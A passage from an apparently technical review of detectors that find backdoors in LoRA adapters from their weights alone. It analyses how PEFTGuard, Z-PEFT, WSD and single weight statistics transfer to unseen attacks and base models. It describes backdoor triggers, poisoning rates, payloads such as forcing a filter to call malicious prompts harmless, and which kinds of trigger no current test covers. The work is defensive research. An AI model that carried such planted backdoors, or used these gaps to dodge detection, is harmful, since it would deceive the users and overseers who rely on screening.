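Training on several attacks together raised accuracy on unseen attacks to between 90% and 95%. This is the strongest published evidence that a weight-based detector can catch a new trigger at a threshold fixed in advance. Accuracy on StyleBkd did not improve, since training on Syntactic alone had already given 95%. Three of the four combined classifiers scored 93% to 95% on the attacks they trained on, whereas classifiers trained on a single attack had scored at least 98% on that attack.

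### Which part of the remedy helps

Sun and colleagues then removed parts of the remedy, using Syntactic as the unseen attack each time:

| Training attacks | Contrastive loss | Networks averaged | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent, RIPPLES | yes | 3 | 50% | 0.815 |
| RIPPLES, StyleBkd | yes | 3 | 57% | 0.971 |
| InsertSent, StyleBkd | yes | 3 | 59% | 0.973 |
| InsertSent, RIPPLES, StyleBkd | yes | none | 68% | 0.972 |
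| InsertSent, RIPPLES, StyleBkd | no | 3 | 74% | 0.936 |
| InsertSent, RIPPLES, StyleBkd | yes | 2 | 85% | 0.988 |
| InsertSent, RIPPLES, StyleBkd | yes | 3 | 91% | 0.993 |

Averaging mainly corrected the threshold. With three training attacks and the contrastive loss, it raised accuracy from 68% to 91%, but AUC only from 0.972 to 0.993. Adding training attacks had a similar effect. Training on StyleBkd and one other attack was enough for an AUC of 0.97, but accuracy stayed below 60% until the training set had all three.

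The contrastive loss improved the ordering more than averaging did, raising AUC from 0.936 to 0.993. The ablation has no row for training on three attacks with neither technique, so the effect of the extra attacks alone is unclear. Training on more attacks does not always help. Even with both techniques, the classifier trained on InsertSent and RIPPLES had an AUC of 0.815 on Syntactic, lower than the 0.892 from training on InsertSent alone.

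Every row of the ablation uses results on Syntactic, the attack that was supposed to be unknown. If Sun and colleagues chose the number of networks from these results, they used Syntactic to design the detector, and the 91% is probably somewhat optimistic. The results on the other three attacks are about as good and don't have this problem in the same form. Sun and colleagues say they chose Syntactic because it was the hardest attack to transfer to. It was the hardest by accuracy, but InsertSent was the hardest by average AUC and also has the lowest AUC after the remedy.

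### Z-PEFT with one training attack or three

Pitzalis and colleagues ran the same kind of test with Z-PEFT, which uses singular values instead of the full weight updates. When trained on one AG News attack and tested on another, Z-PEFT had an average AUC of 0.872, compared with 0.815 for PEFTGuard and 0.479 for WSD. Its 12 results ranged from 0.601 (trained on Syntactic, tested on RIPPLES) to 0.996 (trained on StyleBkd, tested on Syntactic).

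Training on three attacks and testing on the fourth raised Z-PEFT's average to 0.943. It used ordinary logistic regression, with no contrastive loss or averaging. The next table compares these results with the average AUC of the three classifiers that each trained on a single other attack:

| Attack tested | Trained on one other attack, average AUC | Trained on all three others, AUC |
|---|---|---|
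| InsertSent | 0.912 | 0.949 |
| RIPPLES | 0.767 | 0.926 |
| Syntactic | 0.896 | 0.910 |
| StyleBkd | 0.912 | 0.989 |

The extra attacks helped most with RIPPLES and very little with Syntactic. Pitzalis and colleagues instead compare the combined classifier with the best of the three single-attack classifiers. By that measure, the extra attacks make almost no difference on average, and the score on Syntactic falls from 0.996 to 0.910. But a defender facing an unknown attack can't tell which single-attack classifier will be best, so comparing with the average of the three is more practical.

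WSD's results provide little evidence about transfer, because the five-number version that Pitzalis and colleagues tested did about as badly on attacks in its training set as on attacks absent from it. Its AUC depended mostly on which attack it was tested on. The AUC on InsertSent was between 0.365 and 0.411 whichever of the other three attacks was used for training, and the AUC on StyleBkd was about 0.6. The classifier seems to have ranked the adapters in much the same order regardless of its training data.

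No published test covers the current 20-number version of WSD on an unseen attack. Its perfect closed-world score comes from a benchmark with two kinds of trigger, rare tokens and phrases. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* describes both kinds as appearing in calibration and in testing. Calibrating on the rare tokens alone and testing on the phrases would measure transfer to an unseen kind of trigger without requiring new adapters.

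### Z-PEFT with a mixed training set

In the hardest test, Z-PEFT trained on many datasets, attacks, ranks and PEFT methods together, with one configuration left out:

| Configuration left out | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, InsertSent | 0.936 | 89.3% |
| AG News, RIPPLES | 0.941 | 91.5% |
| AG News, Syntactic | 0.878 | 86.1% |
| AG News, StyleBkd | 0.998 | 97.9% |
| toxic-backdoors-alpaca | 0.635 | 64.0% |

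The AG News results average 0.938, about the same as when Z-PEFT trained only on the other AG News attacks. The test may also be easier than it looks. Pitzalis and colleagues call the four attacks unseen but do not say that they also removed PADBench's IMDB adapters with the same attacks from training. If those adapters stayed in, the classifier had already trained on backdoors with the same kind of trigger and, for InsertSent, probably the same sentence.

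The result on toxic-backdoors-alpaca has no such ambiguity, since PADBench uses its trigger, the word "SolidGoldMagikarp", in only one setting for language models. The backdoor makes the model produce toxic text. Neither the trigger nor the output seems very new, because the training set included other rare-word triggers, in RIPPLES, and other backdoors that produce toxic text, in toxic-backdoors-hard. Still, the AUC was only 0.635. The accuracy of 64% corresponds to 90 missed backdoors and 90 false alarms among 500 adapters. Z-PEFT made no errors on this dataset when its training set included it, so the adapters contain a usable signal.

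Pitzalis and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the different style of attack, but the unfamiliar benign adapters could matter as much. Leaving out this configuration also removes its benign adapters, so the benign and backdoored adapters in the test both come from a dataset absent from training. In the AG News tests, the classifier has always trained on benign adapters for the same task. A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding the benign toxic-backdoors-alpaca adapters to the training set, leaving out the backdoored ones, and testing again. If the AUC rose to about 0.94, the unfamiliar benign adapters would be the main problem.

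A user who screens adapters from strangers will usually face both an unfamiliar task and an unfamiliar trigger. The 0.635 is a single result, but it was measured under conditions closer to that situation than the AG News figures were.

### Accuracy with the number of backdoors known

Z-PEFT's accuracies, including those on unseen attacks, use a threshold set from the known number of backdoored test adapters. This corrects for a general shift in the scores of one group, the problem that reduced PEFTGuard's accuracy to 50%.

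To estimate this effect roughly, suppose that the scores of benign and backdoored adapters follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the test set has equal numbers of each. When PEFTGuard transferred from StyleBkd to Syntactic, its AUC was 0.849, which would give an accuracy of about 77% under this rule, but its actual accuracy was 50%. When it transferred from InsertSent to StyleBkd, its AUC was 0.965, which would give about 90%, but its actual accuracy was 64%. Comparing its accuracies with Z-PEFT's would therefore exaggerate the difference between the detectors.

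It is unknown how well Z-PEFT would perform on an unseen attack at a fixed threshold. Pitzalis and colleagues use logistic regression's natural threshold, a score of 0.5, as the decision boundary when they explain individual predictions, but they do not report accuracy at that threshold for unseen attacks.

A detector can also wrongly flag a larger share of benign adapters than its accuracy suggests if they are a minority of the test set. All eight of Z-PEFT's accuracies on unseen AG News attacks match a whole number of errors in 375 adapters. That total would result from testing on the 250 backdoored adapters for one attack and half of the 250 benign ones, with the other half used for training. If so, the 93.1% accuracy on InsertSent, after training on the other three attacks, means the detector missed 13 backdoored adapters (5%) and wrongly flagged 13 benign ones (10%). The same calculation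 gives 8% and 16% for RIPPLES.

### PEFTGuard's results under a time limit

Pitzalis and colleagues also ran PEFTGuard themselves on three attacks at a time, and found an average AUC of 0.840, about ten points below Z-PEFT. But Sun and colleagues had already published results for the same four unseen attacks, and they are much better:

| Attack left out | PEFTGuard, best single training attack | PEFTGuard, run by Pitzalis and colleagues | PEFTGuard with contrastive loss and averaging | Z-PEFT |
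|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.845 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.949 |
| RIPPLES | 0.851 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.926 |
| Syntactic | 0.892 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.910 |
| StyleBkd | 0.986 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.943 |

The new run had a 24-hour limit. Because the program had to load adapters from disk during the run, it completed only about three passes through the data. Pitzalis and colleagues describe only the basic network and mention neither the contrastive loss nor the averaging.

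Their PEFTGuard did worse on all four attacks than the best classifier that Sun and colleagues had trained on a single attack. That consistent shortfall, which reached ten points on StyleBkd, suggests that the network had not finished training, even though the best of several classifiers is a demanding standard. The missing contrastive loss could also have contributed. The ten-point gap shows what PEFTGuard achieved in a day on those machines, which matters to anyone with similar equipment, but it doesn't show that singular values transfer better between attacks than full weight updates do.

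Z-PEFT has no clear advantage over PEFTGuard's published remedy. It did better on InsertSent and worse on RIPPLES and Syntactic, and the two were equal on StyleBkd. Their averages differ by 0.02, which is small for test sets of this size, since an AUC near 0.95 from 50 benign and 50 backdoored adapters is uncertain by about 0.05 either way. The largest difference is on Syntactic, the attack Sun and colleagues used in their ablation. A fair comparison would give both detectors the same split of the adapters, train both fully, and fix both thresholds beforehand.

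### Swapped rows and columns

For the tests with one training attack, Pitzalis and colleagues copied PEFTGuard's AUCs from Sun and colleagues into a table beside their own, but the training and test attacks appear to be swapped in the copied figures.

In Sun and colleagues' table, each column is a training attack and each row a test attack. The 95.33% they report in the text for training on Syntactic and testing on StyleBkd confirms this. In the Z-PEFT table, each row is a training attack, which follows from the changes Pitzalis and colleagues report when they move from one training attack to three. For RIPPLES, the combined classifier's AUC is 0.926, a reported gain of 5.35 points over the best single-attack result. That earlier best must be about 0.872, which is the highest of the other attacks' results in the RIPPLES column, while the highest in the RIPPLES row is 0.903. The changes for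 the other three attacks also match the columns.

The PEFTGuard figures are nevertheless in the same rows and columns as in the original. For example, the cell for training on InsertSent and testing on RIPPLES contains 0.670, but Sun and colleagues found 0.851 for that pair and 0.670 for training on RIPPLES and testing on InsertSent.

The swap does not change the average of 0.815, because the same 12 numbers are in the table either way. Z-PEFT also still has the higher AUC in 8 of the 12 pairs, though not the same eight. What changes is the pattern:

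| Trained on | PEFTGuard, as printed beside Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, corrected | Z-PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.744 | 0.903 | 0.876 |
| RIPPLES | 0.825 | 0.685 | 0.858 |
| Syntactic | 0.821 | 0.886 | 0.813 |
| StyleBkd | 0.871 | 0.787 | 0.940 |

Each figure is the average AUC on the three attacks absent from training. In the printed figures, Z-PEFT scores higher for every training attack except Syntactic, where the two methods are nearly equal. In the corrected figures, PEFTGuard scores higher when the training attack is InsertSent or Syntactic, and Z-PEFT scores much higher when it is RIPPLES or StyleBkd. Z-PEFT's higher overall average therefore comes entirely from those last two. Its AUC also varies less with the choice of training attack, which would help a defender who has examples of only one.

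### Triggers and payloads that no test covers

In all of these tests, the payload (the behaviour that the trigger sets off) also appeared in training. All the AG News backdoors make the model answer "World", so a classifier could do well in those tests by detecting signs that an adapter has learned to force that answer, and it might miss a backdoor with any other output. When Pitzalis and colleagues left out toxic-backdoors-alpaca, the training set still contained other adapters that produce toxic text.

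PADBench lacks many harmful payloads. Sun and colleagues mention backdoors that leak private information or expose training data, but PADBench includes neither. It also has no adapters that write insecure code, misuse tools or slant their answers slightly. The backdoor in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* makes a security filter label malicious prompts as harmless. This attack is closer to the AG News attacks because it also forces one label, but no one has tested PEFTGuard or Z-PEFT on it.

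The triggers are almost as limited. No test covers a trigger that depends on meaning, such as a topic or a date, or one spread over several turns of a conversation. Sun and colleagues cite an attack with cross-lingual triggers and two attacks designed for adapters, POLISHED and FUSION, but PADBench includes none of the three. Because every PADBench attack uses a 5% poisoning rate, no test combines a new trigger with a different poisoning rate.

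A classifier could struggle even with a new trigger phrase of a familiar kind. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* compares two fixed phrases on the same base model, with the same task and payload. The first, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", cites an internet standard. With 25 poisoned examples it worked every time, and the adapter also responded to citations of other RFCs. The second, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", worked 79% of the time with the same number of examples. That adapter still responded when the verb or ending changed, but not when the capitalization was wrong, and it did not respond to the other kinds of phrase tested. Both attacks would count as InsertSent, but the two adapters had learned different sorts of rule.

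PADBench's InsertSent adapters for AG News all use the same trigger sentence, so detecting them doesn't show that a detector would work on other sentences. A simple first test would train a detector on adapters backdoored with one sentence and test it on adapters backdoored with twenty others, keeping the dataset and payload the same. No one appears to have published such a test.

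## Transfer to other base models

A detector may work on several base models because researchers retrained it for each one, or because a detector trained once also works on adapters for a new model. Sun and colleagues, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, and Pitzalis and colleagues all show that retraining works. Each group trained a separate classifier for every base model it tested and got closed-world scores close to 100%. None reports testing a classifier on adapters for a base model that was absent from its training set.

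The papers' wording makes it easy to confuse a method that works on several base models with a trained classifier that transfers between them. Pitzalis and colleagues define zero-shot detection broadly enough to include unseen architectures, but none of their experiments tests a classifier on a base model left out of its training. From closed-world results on five models, they conclude that Z-PEFT "is not tied to a single model family." This is true of the method, but each trained classifier is tied to one model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues say that using three model families tests whether the backdoor signature transfers across architectures, but they fitted new averages, weights and thresholds for each family.

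A detector that transferred would spare the defender from making a new set of backdoored adapters for each base model.

### Why the weights of different models are hard to compare

The most obvious obstacle is size. Sun and colleagues name PEFTGuard's fixed input size as the reason it cannot move freely between language models. The base models in PADBench differ in depth, width and attention layout, as these five show:

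| Base model | Layers | Query matrix | Value matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 4,096 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 32 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 4,096 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,024 × 4,096 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 5,120 × 5,120 | 5,120 × 5,120 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 768 × 768 | 768 × 768 |

Llama-3-8B has a smaller value matrix because it uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one value head. Its 32 query heads share eight value heads.

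Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat have the same dimensions, so a PEFTGuard or Z-PEFT classifier trained on one model's adapters could also run on the other's. PADBench contains 500 rank-256 adapters from toxic-backdoors-hard for each model. Testing transfer between the two models would therefore require no new adapters or changes to either detector, but no one appears to have published such a test.

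PEFTGuard might well fail such a test, because arrays of the same size can have different meanings. The internal dimensions of a model have no natural order. Someone could shuffle the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B's hidden vectors and rearrange the rows and columns of every weight matrix to match. The model would produce the same text, but the entries of its adapters would be in different places, so PEFTGuard would receive a scrambled array. Two separately trained models differ at least this much. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) describes the problem as incompatible internal coordinates. Shrinking the arrays to a common size, as Sun and colleagues tried, does not solve it.

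Reordering the input dimensions with a permutation matrix P changes the weight update from ΔW to ΔWPᵀ but leaves its singular values the same. The spectral detectors still depend on the positions of heads and layers, however. Z-PEFT assigns each feature to a particular head in a particular layer, and the fifth head of one model does not correspond to the fifth head of another. WSD uses the 21st layer of every model, regardless of the model's depth.

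*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* lists three existing ways to move an adapter from one base model to another: projecting it into a subspace, re-basing it, and aligning the two models' coordinates using a few examples. A defender could in principle convert an adapter from an unfamiliar base model to a familiar one and then classify it. However, a conversion that preserves the adapter's performance on its main task might still obscure the much weaker signal of a backdoor.

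### How strongly the model family shapes the features

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 2,104 adapters for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They averaged WSD's five statistics over all the weight updates in each adapter, standardized the results, and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of adapters. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), with 0 meaning unrelated. The average was 0.322 for adapters for the same base model and −0.154 for adapters for different ones.

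The negative figure does not mean that the families are opposites. Standardizing all the adapters together makes each feature average zero, so the similarity over all pairs must also be close to zero. With three families of equal size, about a third of the pairs are within a family and two thirds are across families, and

0.322 × 1/3 − 0.154 × 2/3 ≈ 0.005

The −0.154 therefore follows almost directly from the 0.322. The useful finding is that adapters differ more by base model than by whether they contain a backdoor.

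The families also shared a weaker pattern. Two adapters from different families were more alike on average when both were benign or both were backdoored than when only one was backdoored. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues conclude that backdoored adapters are displaced from the benign adapters of their own family rather than forming one universal cluster. If the displacement had the same direction in every family, a defender could standardize a new family's features using only its benign adapters and keep the classifier weights from another family.

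Their results for single features make this less promising. The feature that best separated benign from backdoored adapters was concentration for Qwen (AUC 0.832), kurtosis for Llama (0.979) and entropy for Gemma (0.823). These figures count an AUC of 0.2 as 0.8, because a feature may be higher in backdoored adapters for one model and lower for another. A classifier weight with the wrong sign would lower the scores of backdoored adapters and could reverse the ranking, as happened with AdaLoRA. The trained classifiers also relied on different matrices, mostly the value matrix for Qwen but the query, key and output matrices for Llama.

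WSD takes 20 numbers as input for every model family, so testing each family's classifier on the other two would take very little work. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not report these six tests.

### One statistic on three base models

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle followed a single weight statistic from one base model to others. Most of the experiments used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with rank-16 adapters that change seven matrices in each of the model's 28 layers, or 196 matrices in all. For each matrix with d rows and k columns, Lelle computed

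n = ‖BA‖ / √(dk)

where ‖BA‖ is the Frobenius norm of the weight update. This is the root-mean-square size of the update's entries, so large and small matrices are easier to compare. The detector's score is the standard deviation of the 196 values of n. It is high when some matrices change much more than others.

Lelle trained four clean adapters with different random seeds and 30 adapters on data that included 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The table gives their scores, along with results from smaller tests at two other ranks and a test on Qwen 2.5 7B. Scores are in units of 10⁻⁵, and the numbers of adapters are in brackets.

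| Base model | Rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8 | 7.75–8.13 (3) | 8.29–8.55 (3) | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 16 | 10.24–10.52 (4) | 10.62–11.19 (30) | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 32 | 12.55–12.81 (3) | 13.04–13.43 (3) | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 | 5.78–6.32 (4) | 5.73–6.42 (19) | 0.645 |

At rank 16, the scores separate the poisoned adapters from the clean ones perfectly, but by a narrow margin. The lowest poisoned score is 0.10 above the highest clean score. That gap is about 1% of the score and about a third of the range of the four clean adapters' scores. Lelle describes the gap as roughly ten times larger than the clean adapters' spread, which is inconsistent with these figures.

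The score also does not measure whether a backdoor works. Three other rank-16 adapters, trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, had attack success rates of 0% to 2%, no higher than the clean adapter's. Their scores were 10.60, 11.01 and 11.13, all above the highest clean score. The score may reflect the contradictory labels in the training data, in which case an adapter without a backdoor could also score high if it was trained on carelessly labelled data.

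The ranges in the table also show why each rank needs its own threshold. To set one, a defender needs clean adapters of that rank.

### What went wrong on the 7B model

The rank-16 threshold from the 1.5B model would flag none of the 7B adapters, because their scores are about 40% lower. A new threshold, which helps when the rank changes, would not help much here because the clean and poisoned scores overlap almost completely. Lelle found that 11 of the 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest clean one.

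Weak backdoors cannot explain this. The three 7B adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples had an average attack success rate of 96%, compared with 31% for the 1.5B adapters trained with the same number. Yet the 7B adapters' average score was 6.13, the same as the clean adapters' average.

The random seed affected the scores more than poisoning did. Adapters trained with seed 1, clean or poisoned, all scored between 5.73 and 6.00, while those trained with seed 42 all scored between 6.23 and 6.42. Poisoning raised the average score by only a quarter of the clean adapters' standard deviation on the 7B model, compared with about four times the standard deviation on the 1.5B model. Lelle attributes the variation between seeds to the random starting weights, but the seed also set the order of the training examples and which ones were poisoned, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

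Lelle suggests measuring how each adapter differs from a set of clean adapters for the same base model. Subtracting the clean adapters' average from the final score would not improve the AUC on the 7B model, because it would shift every score equally without changing their order. Comparing adapters matrix by matrix might do better, since it could give less weight to matrices that vary a lot between seeds.

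### A different statistic for Llama

Lelle also trained three clean and three poisoned adapters for Llama 3.2 1B, and computed the same set of 19 candidate statistics for all three base models. The table shows the AUCs of six of them:

| Statistic | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of n | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average n, all matrices | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
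| Average n, MLP matrices | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Average n, attention matrices | 0.900 | 0.605 | 1.000 |
| Ratio of attention n to MLP n | 0.992 | 0.526 | 0.778 |
| Average entropy, MLP matrices | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |

The standard deviation, which was the best statistic on the smaller Qwen model, was close to useless on Llama. Poisoning seems to have enlarged the Llama updates in general, so their average size separated poisoned adapters from clean ones instead, but the lowest poisoned average was only 1.1% above the highest clean one.

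One possible reason is that the same training data taught the two models different backdoors. After training on the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", the Qwen adapters responded to RFC citations in general, while the two Llama adapters with strong backdoors responded to almost any prompt that began with a lowercase "per", including one that began with "perfunctory". Lelle suggests that a narrow rule changes a few matrices a lot, which raises the standard deviation, while a broad rule changes many matrices a little, which raises the average. Lelle acknowledges that this is a hypothesis, and it rests on only two base models. If it is right, aligning the models' coordinates would not be enough to make a shared detector work, because the backdoors differ.

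Lelle's other detector, which runs the model, did transfer. It adds various prefixes to malicious prompts and measures how much more often the most effective prefix gets them labelled harmless than the average prefix does. A threshold set on Qwen 2.5 1.5B correctly classified all seven adapters tested on the 7B model and all four tested on Llama. Error rates are comparable across models, unlike the sizes of weight updates. But this detector depends on trying a prefix similar to the trigger. With a different trigger and no similar prefix in the test, it could not reliably separate clean from poisoned adapters, even on the model it was calibrated for.

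### The best of 19 statistics on a few clean adapters

Lelle chose the best statistic and its threshold using the same adapters used to compute the reported scores. With so few adapters, a useless statistic can get a perfect score this way.

If none of the 19 statistics were related to poisoning, some could still separate the three clean adapters from the three poisoned ones by chance. The six adapters can fall in 20 different orders, counting only which group each belongs to, and two of these separate the groups perfectly, with either the poisoned or the clean adapters on top. Each statistic would therefore have a 10% chance of perfect separation, and on average 1.9 of the 19 would achieve it. Lelle found four on Llama, but three of them are averages of the same norms, so those three are close to a single result.

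The average over all matrices has somewhat better support than this suggests. It had already scored 0.983 on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where poisoned adapters tended to have higher averages than clean ones. If it had been chosen in advance for Llama, the probability of perfect separation in that direction by chance would have been 5%. Its score of 0.684 on the 7B model is much weaker evidence, because with only four clean adapters, random scores would do at least that well more than 10% of the time.

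The perfect separation of clean and poisoned adapters on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the main result, is very unlikely to be due to chance. Four clean and 30 poisoned labels can be arranged in 46,376 orders, and there were only 19 statistics to choose from. The threshold is the result's weak point because it is the highest of just four clean scores. If a fifth clean adapter came from the same recipe, each of the five would be equally likely to score highest, so the new one would have a 20% chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm. Clean adapters made with other data or settings could easily cause false alarms more often.

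A sounder procedure would choose the statistic and threshold on some base models, then test them unchanged on another. Lelle's results include one informal test of this kind. The standard deviation, chosen on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, failed on both other models.

### Attempts to reduce the work for each new model

Newer detectors mostly still need separate calibration for each base model, but they are designed to make it less work. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that searches the weights for the trigger word itself. It requires clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model but no backdoored ones. A defender could therefore calibrate it for a new base model without planting any backdoors, but would still have to repeat the calibration for each model.

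*SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in AI agents that use tools, compares a suspect model with a benign one instead of giving it an absolute score. The benign model is trained by the same recipe on the same data, without the poisoned examples. The study uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers, to measure how far each model's weights have moved from the base model. The backdoored models had moved further than the benign ones at both sizes tested, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, even after the same number of training steps.

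Such a ratio has no units, so it avoids the differences in scale between base models. But half of the training data in these experiments was poisoned, ten times the rate in PADBench, and less poisoning may leave a difference too small to detect. The comparison also requires the clean part of the training data and the training recipe, which someone who downloads a stranger's adapter usually doesn't have.

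*Weight Oracles* trains a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to answer questions about the weights of other networks, such as whether they contain dead neurons. The training set had about 4,400 small transformers with ten kinds of deliberate fault. None had backdoors, but the trained model could still detect some kinds of backdoor. Because it is a language model, it can read inputs of different lengths, whereas PEFTGuard's input size is fixed. However, the networks it read were much smaller than even a small LoRA adapter. No published test appears to show this method, or any other detector that uses only weights, finding backdoors in LoRA adapters for a base model it had no examples of.

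## What the classifiers may be reading in the weights

All three detectors can separate the clean and backdoored adapters that their makers trained, but their high accuracy doesn't show what they respond to. A classifier could work on new attacks if it responds to the hidden rule itself. If it instead responds to a by-product of how the test adapters were made, such as toxic sentences in the training data, it would miss other backdoors and flag harmless adapters.

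### A narrow rule as one strong direction

The usual hypothesis is that a backdoor concentrates an adapter's weight update in a few singular directions. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, which studies adapters for image generators, gives a formula for an update that responds to a single cue:

ΔW = γwaᵀ, so that ΔWx = γ(aᵀx)w

Here a is the input direction that signals the cue, w is the output direction the adapter adds in response, and γ is the strength. In a backdoor, the cue is the trigger. When the input contains it, aᵀx is large and the layer's output moves along w. Otherwise, aᵀx is close to zero and the output hardly changes. This update has only one nonzero singular value, whereas an ordinary task such as following instructions presumably needs many directions.

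A real backdoored adapter learns both a task and a backdoor, so the effect on its singular values depends on which is stronger. Suppose the task contributes three singular values of 2, and the backdoor adds a fourth in a direction perpendicular to the others. If the fourth value is 6, the largest value's share of the total rises from 33% to 50%. If it is 1, the share falls to 29%, because the total grows while the largest value stays at 2. The hypothesis therefore predicts higher concentration only if the backdoor dominates the update, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect.

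They tested each of WSD's five statistics alone on the 500 calibration adapters for each model family. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the four attention matrices:

| Statistic | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.639 | 0.651 | 0.619 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.570 |
| Concentration | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Entropy | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
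| Kurtosis | 0.831 | 0.979 | 0.786 |

Statistics describing the shape of the update separate the two groups much better than those describing its size. However, these AUCs ignore direction, counting 0.2 as 0.8, so they do not show whether the backdoored adapters were the more concentrated ones. Ignoring direction also raises the average AUC of a statistic that can't distinguish the groups from 0.5 to about 0.53 for this number of adapters.

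Kurtosis partly measures concentration too. If the entries of the singular directions behaved like random draws from a bell curve, the kurtosis of a large update would be about

3 + 6 Σσ⁴ / (Σσ²)²

Kurtosis is 9 for an update with one direction and about 3.4 for one with 16 equally strong directions. But on Llama, kurtosis scored far higher than concentration or entropy, so it may also reflect something the singular values miss, such as a few rows or columns with unusually large entries.

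### The payload word in the strongest direction

The most direct evidence for the hypothesis is a test of what the strongest direction encodes. A backdoored adapter in the WSD benchmark may, for example, output "HACKED" when the input contains its trigger. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest singular direction of the output matrix in their Llama adapters and listed the 20 words it promotes most. They recorded the position of the first word related to "HACK", or 21 if the list had none.

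The average position was 21 for benign adapters, so the word never appeared. For backdoored adapters it was 20.35 at a poisoning rate of 1%, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%. An average of 4.75 is possible only if the word appeared for at least 81% of the adapters. So with enough poisoning, the payload usually dominates the strongest direction.

At 1% poisoning, the word was usually unreadable. An average of 20.35 could come from as few as 3% of the adapters if the word ranked first in each. Yet WSD made no errors on a test set that included adapters with 1% poisoning. Either the backdoor dominates those updates in a form the word list does not show, or WSD responds to something else.

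This benchmark's design also makes the hypothesis more likely to hold. Its adapters change only four matrices in one layer, which limits how widely the backdoor can be spread across the weights. The payload is a fixed word, which gives the backdoor an obvious output direction, whereas a backdoor that produces varied toxic text has no single word to look for.

### What Z-PEFT's classifier relies on

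Pitzalis and colleagues used SHAP values to measure how much each feature contributes to Z-PEFT's predictions. For logistic regression, a feature's contribution is

φ = w(x − x̄)

where w is the feature's weight, x is its value for the adapter and x̄ is its average over a background set. The contributions add up to the difference between the adapter's score and the average score, both in log-odds, where 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

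Concentration, kurtosis, entropy, stable rank and effective rank contributed most, while norms and individual singular values generally contributed less. This agrees with WSD's finding that shape matters more than size. Their relative contributions varied between attacks.

The same features can raise one adapter's score and lower another's. In two rank-1,024 adapters, stable rank, effective rank and entropy helped push the clean adapter's score down to −15.55 and the backdoored adapter's up to 16.26. A backdoored QLoRA adapter was narrowly misclassified as clean, with a score of −0.04. Its effective rank and several singular values pointed to a backdoor, but its norms and entropy outweighed them.

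The value matrix contributed the most overall, and its features from layers 20 and 26 ranked highest. The top 20% of combinations of layer, matrix, head and statistic supplied about 95% of the total, but no single combination contributed more than about 0.17 on average. Part of this spread comes from the classifier's L2 penalty, so the spread is not evidence that backdoors themselves are distributed over many heads.

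Pitzalis and colleagues warn that the attributions describe the trained classifier and do not establish what a backdoor causes. The classifier would rely just as heavily on any other difference between the two groups of training adapters. Some features are also functions of each other, so the division of credit between them means little.

### Evidence that size matters more than concentration

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, norm-based statistics separated poisoned adapters from clean ones almost perfectly, while measures of how far the largest singular value dominates had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. Lelle concludes that the data are decisive evidence against a dominant singular direction.

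That conclusion is too strong. Entropy was lower in the poisoned adapters, as the hypothesis predicts, with an AUC of 0.808 over all matrices and 0.917 over the MLP matrices. The comparison also has only four clean adapters. With so few, a useless statistic would normally have an AUC between about 0.2 and 0.8, and a moderately useful one could easily have an AUC of 0.6.

The choice of clean adapters may explain much of the disagreement over norms. In Lelle's experiment, poisoning raised the average norm of each type of MLP matrix by 1.9% to 2.9%, and of each type of attention matrix by 0.4% to 1.4%. Such small changes are visible because all the clean adapters learned the same task from the same data. WSD's benign adapters come from eight datasets, and differences between tasks could easily hide a change of 2%. Norms may therefore be informative only when the defender has clean adapters for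 the same task.

The backdoors also differ in whether they require a new output. An adapter that outputs "HACKED" has to learn a response that its task never requires. Lelle's adapters classify prompts as malicious or harmless, and the backdoor makes them answer "harmless", which they already do for ordinary prompts. These adapters only have to learn a new cue for an existing output, so the backdoor may not need a strong direction of its own.

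The pooling tests that Sun and colleagues ran on PEFTGuard fit either explanation. PEFTGuard still reached an AUC of 0.903 when it kept only the largest entry in each region, but its accuracy fell to 50% when it kept only the average. Large isolated entries would produce this result, and they would also raise WSD's kurtosis. But a general 3% increase in the size of an update could also produce it, because the largest entries would grow by 3% while averages close to zero would barely change.

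### Which matrices the backdoor needs

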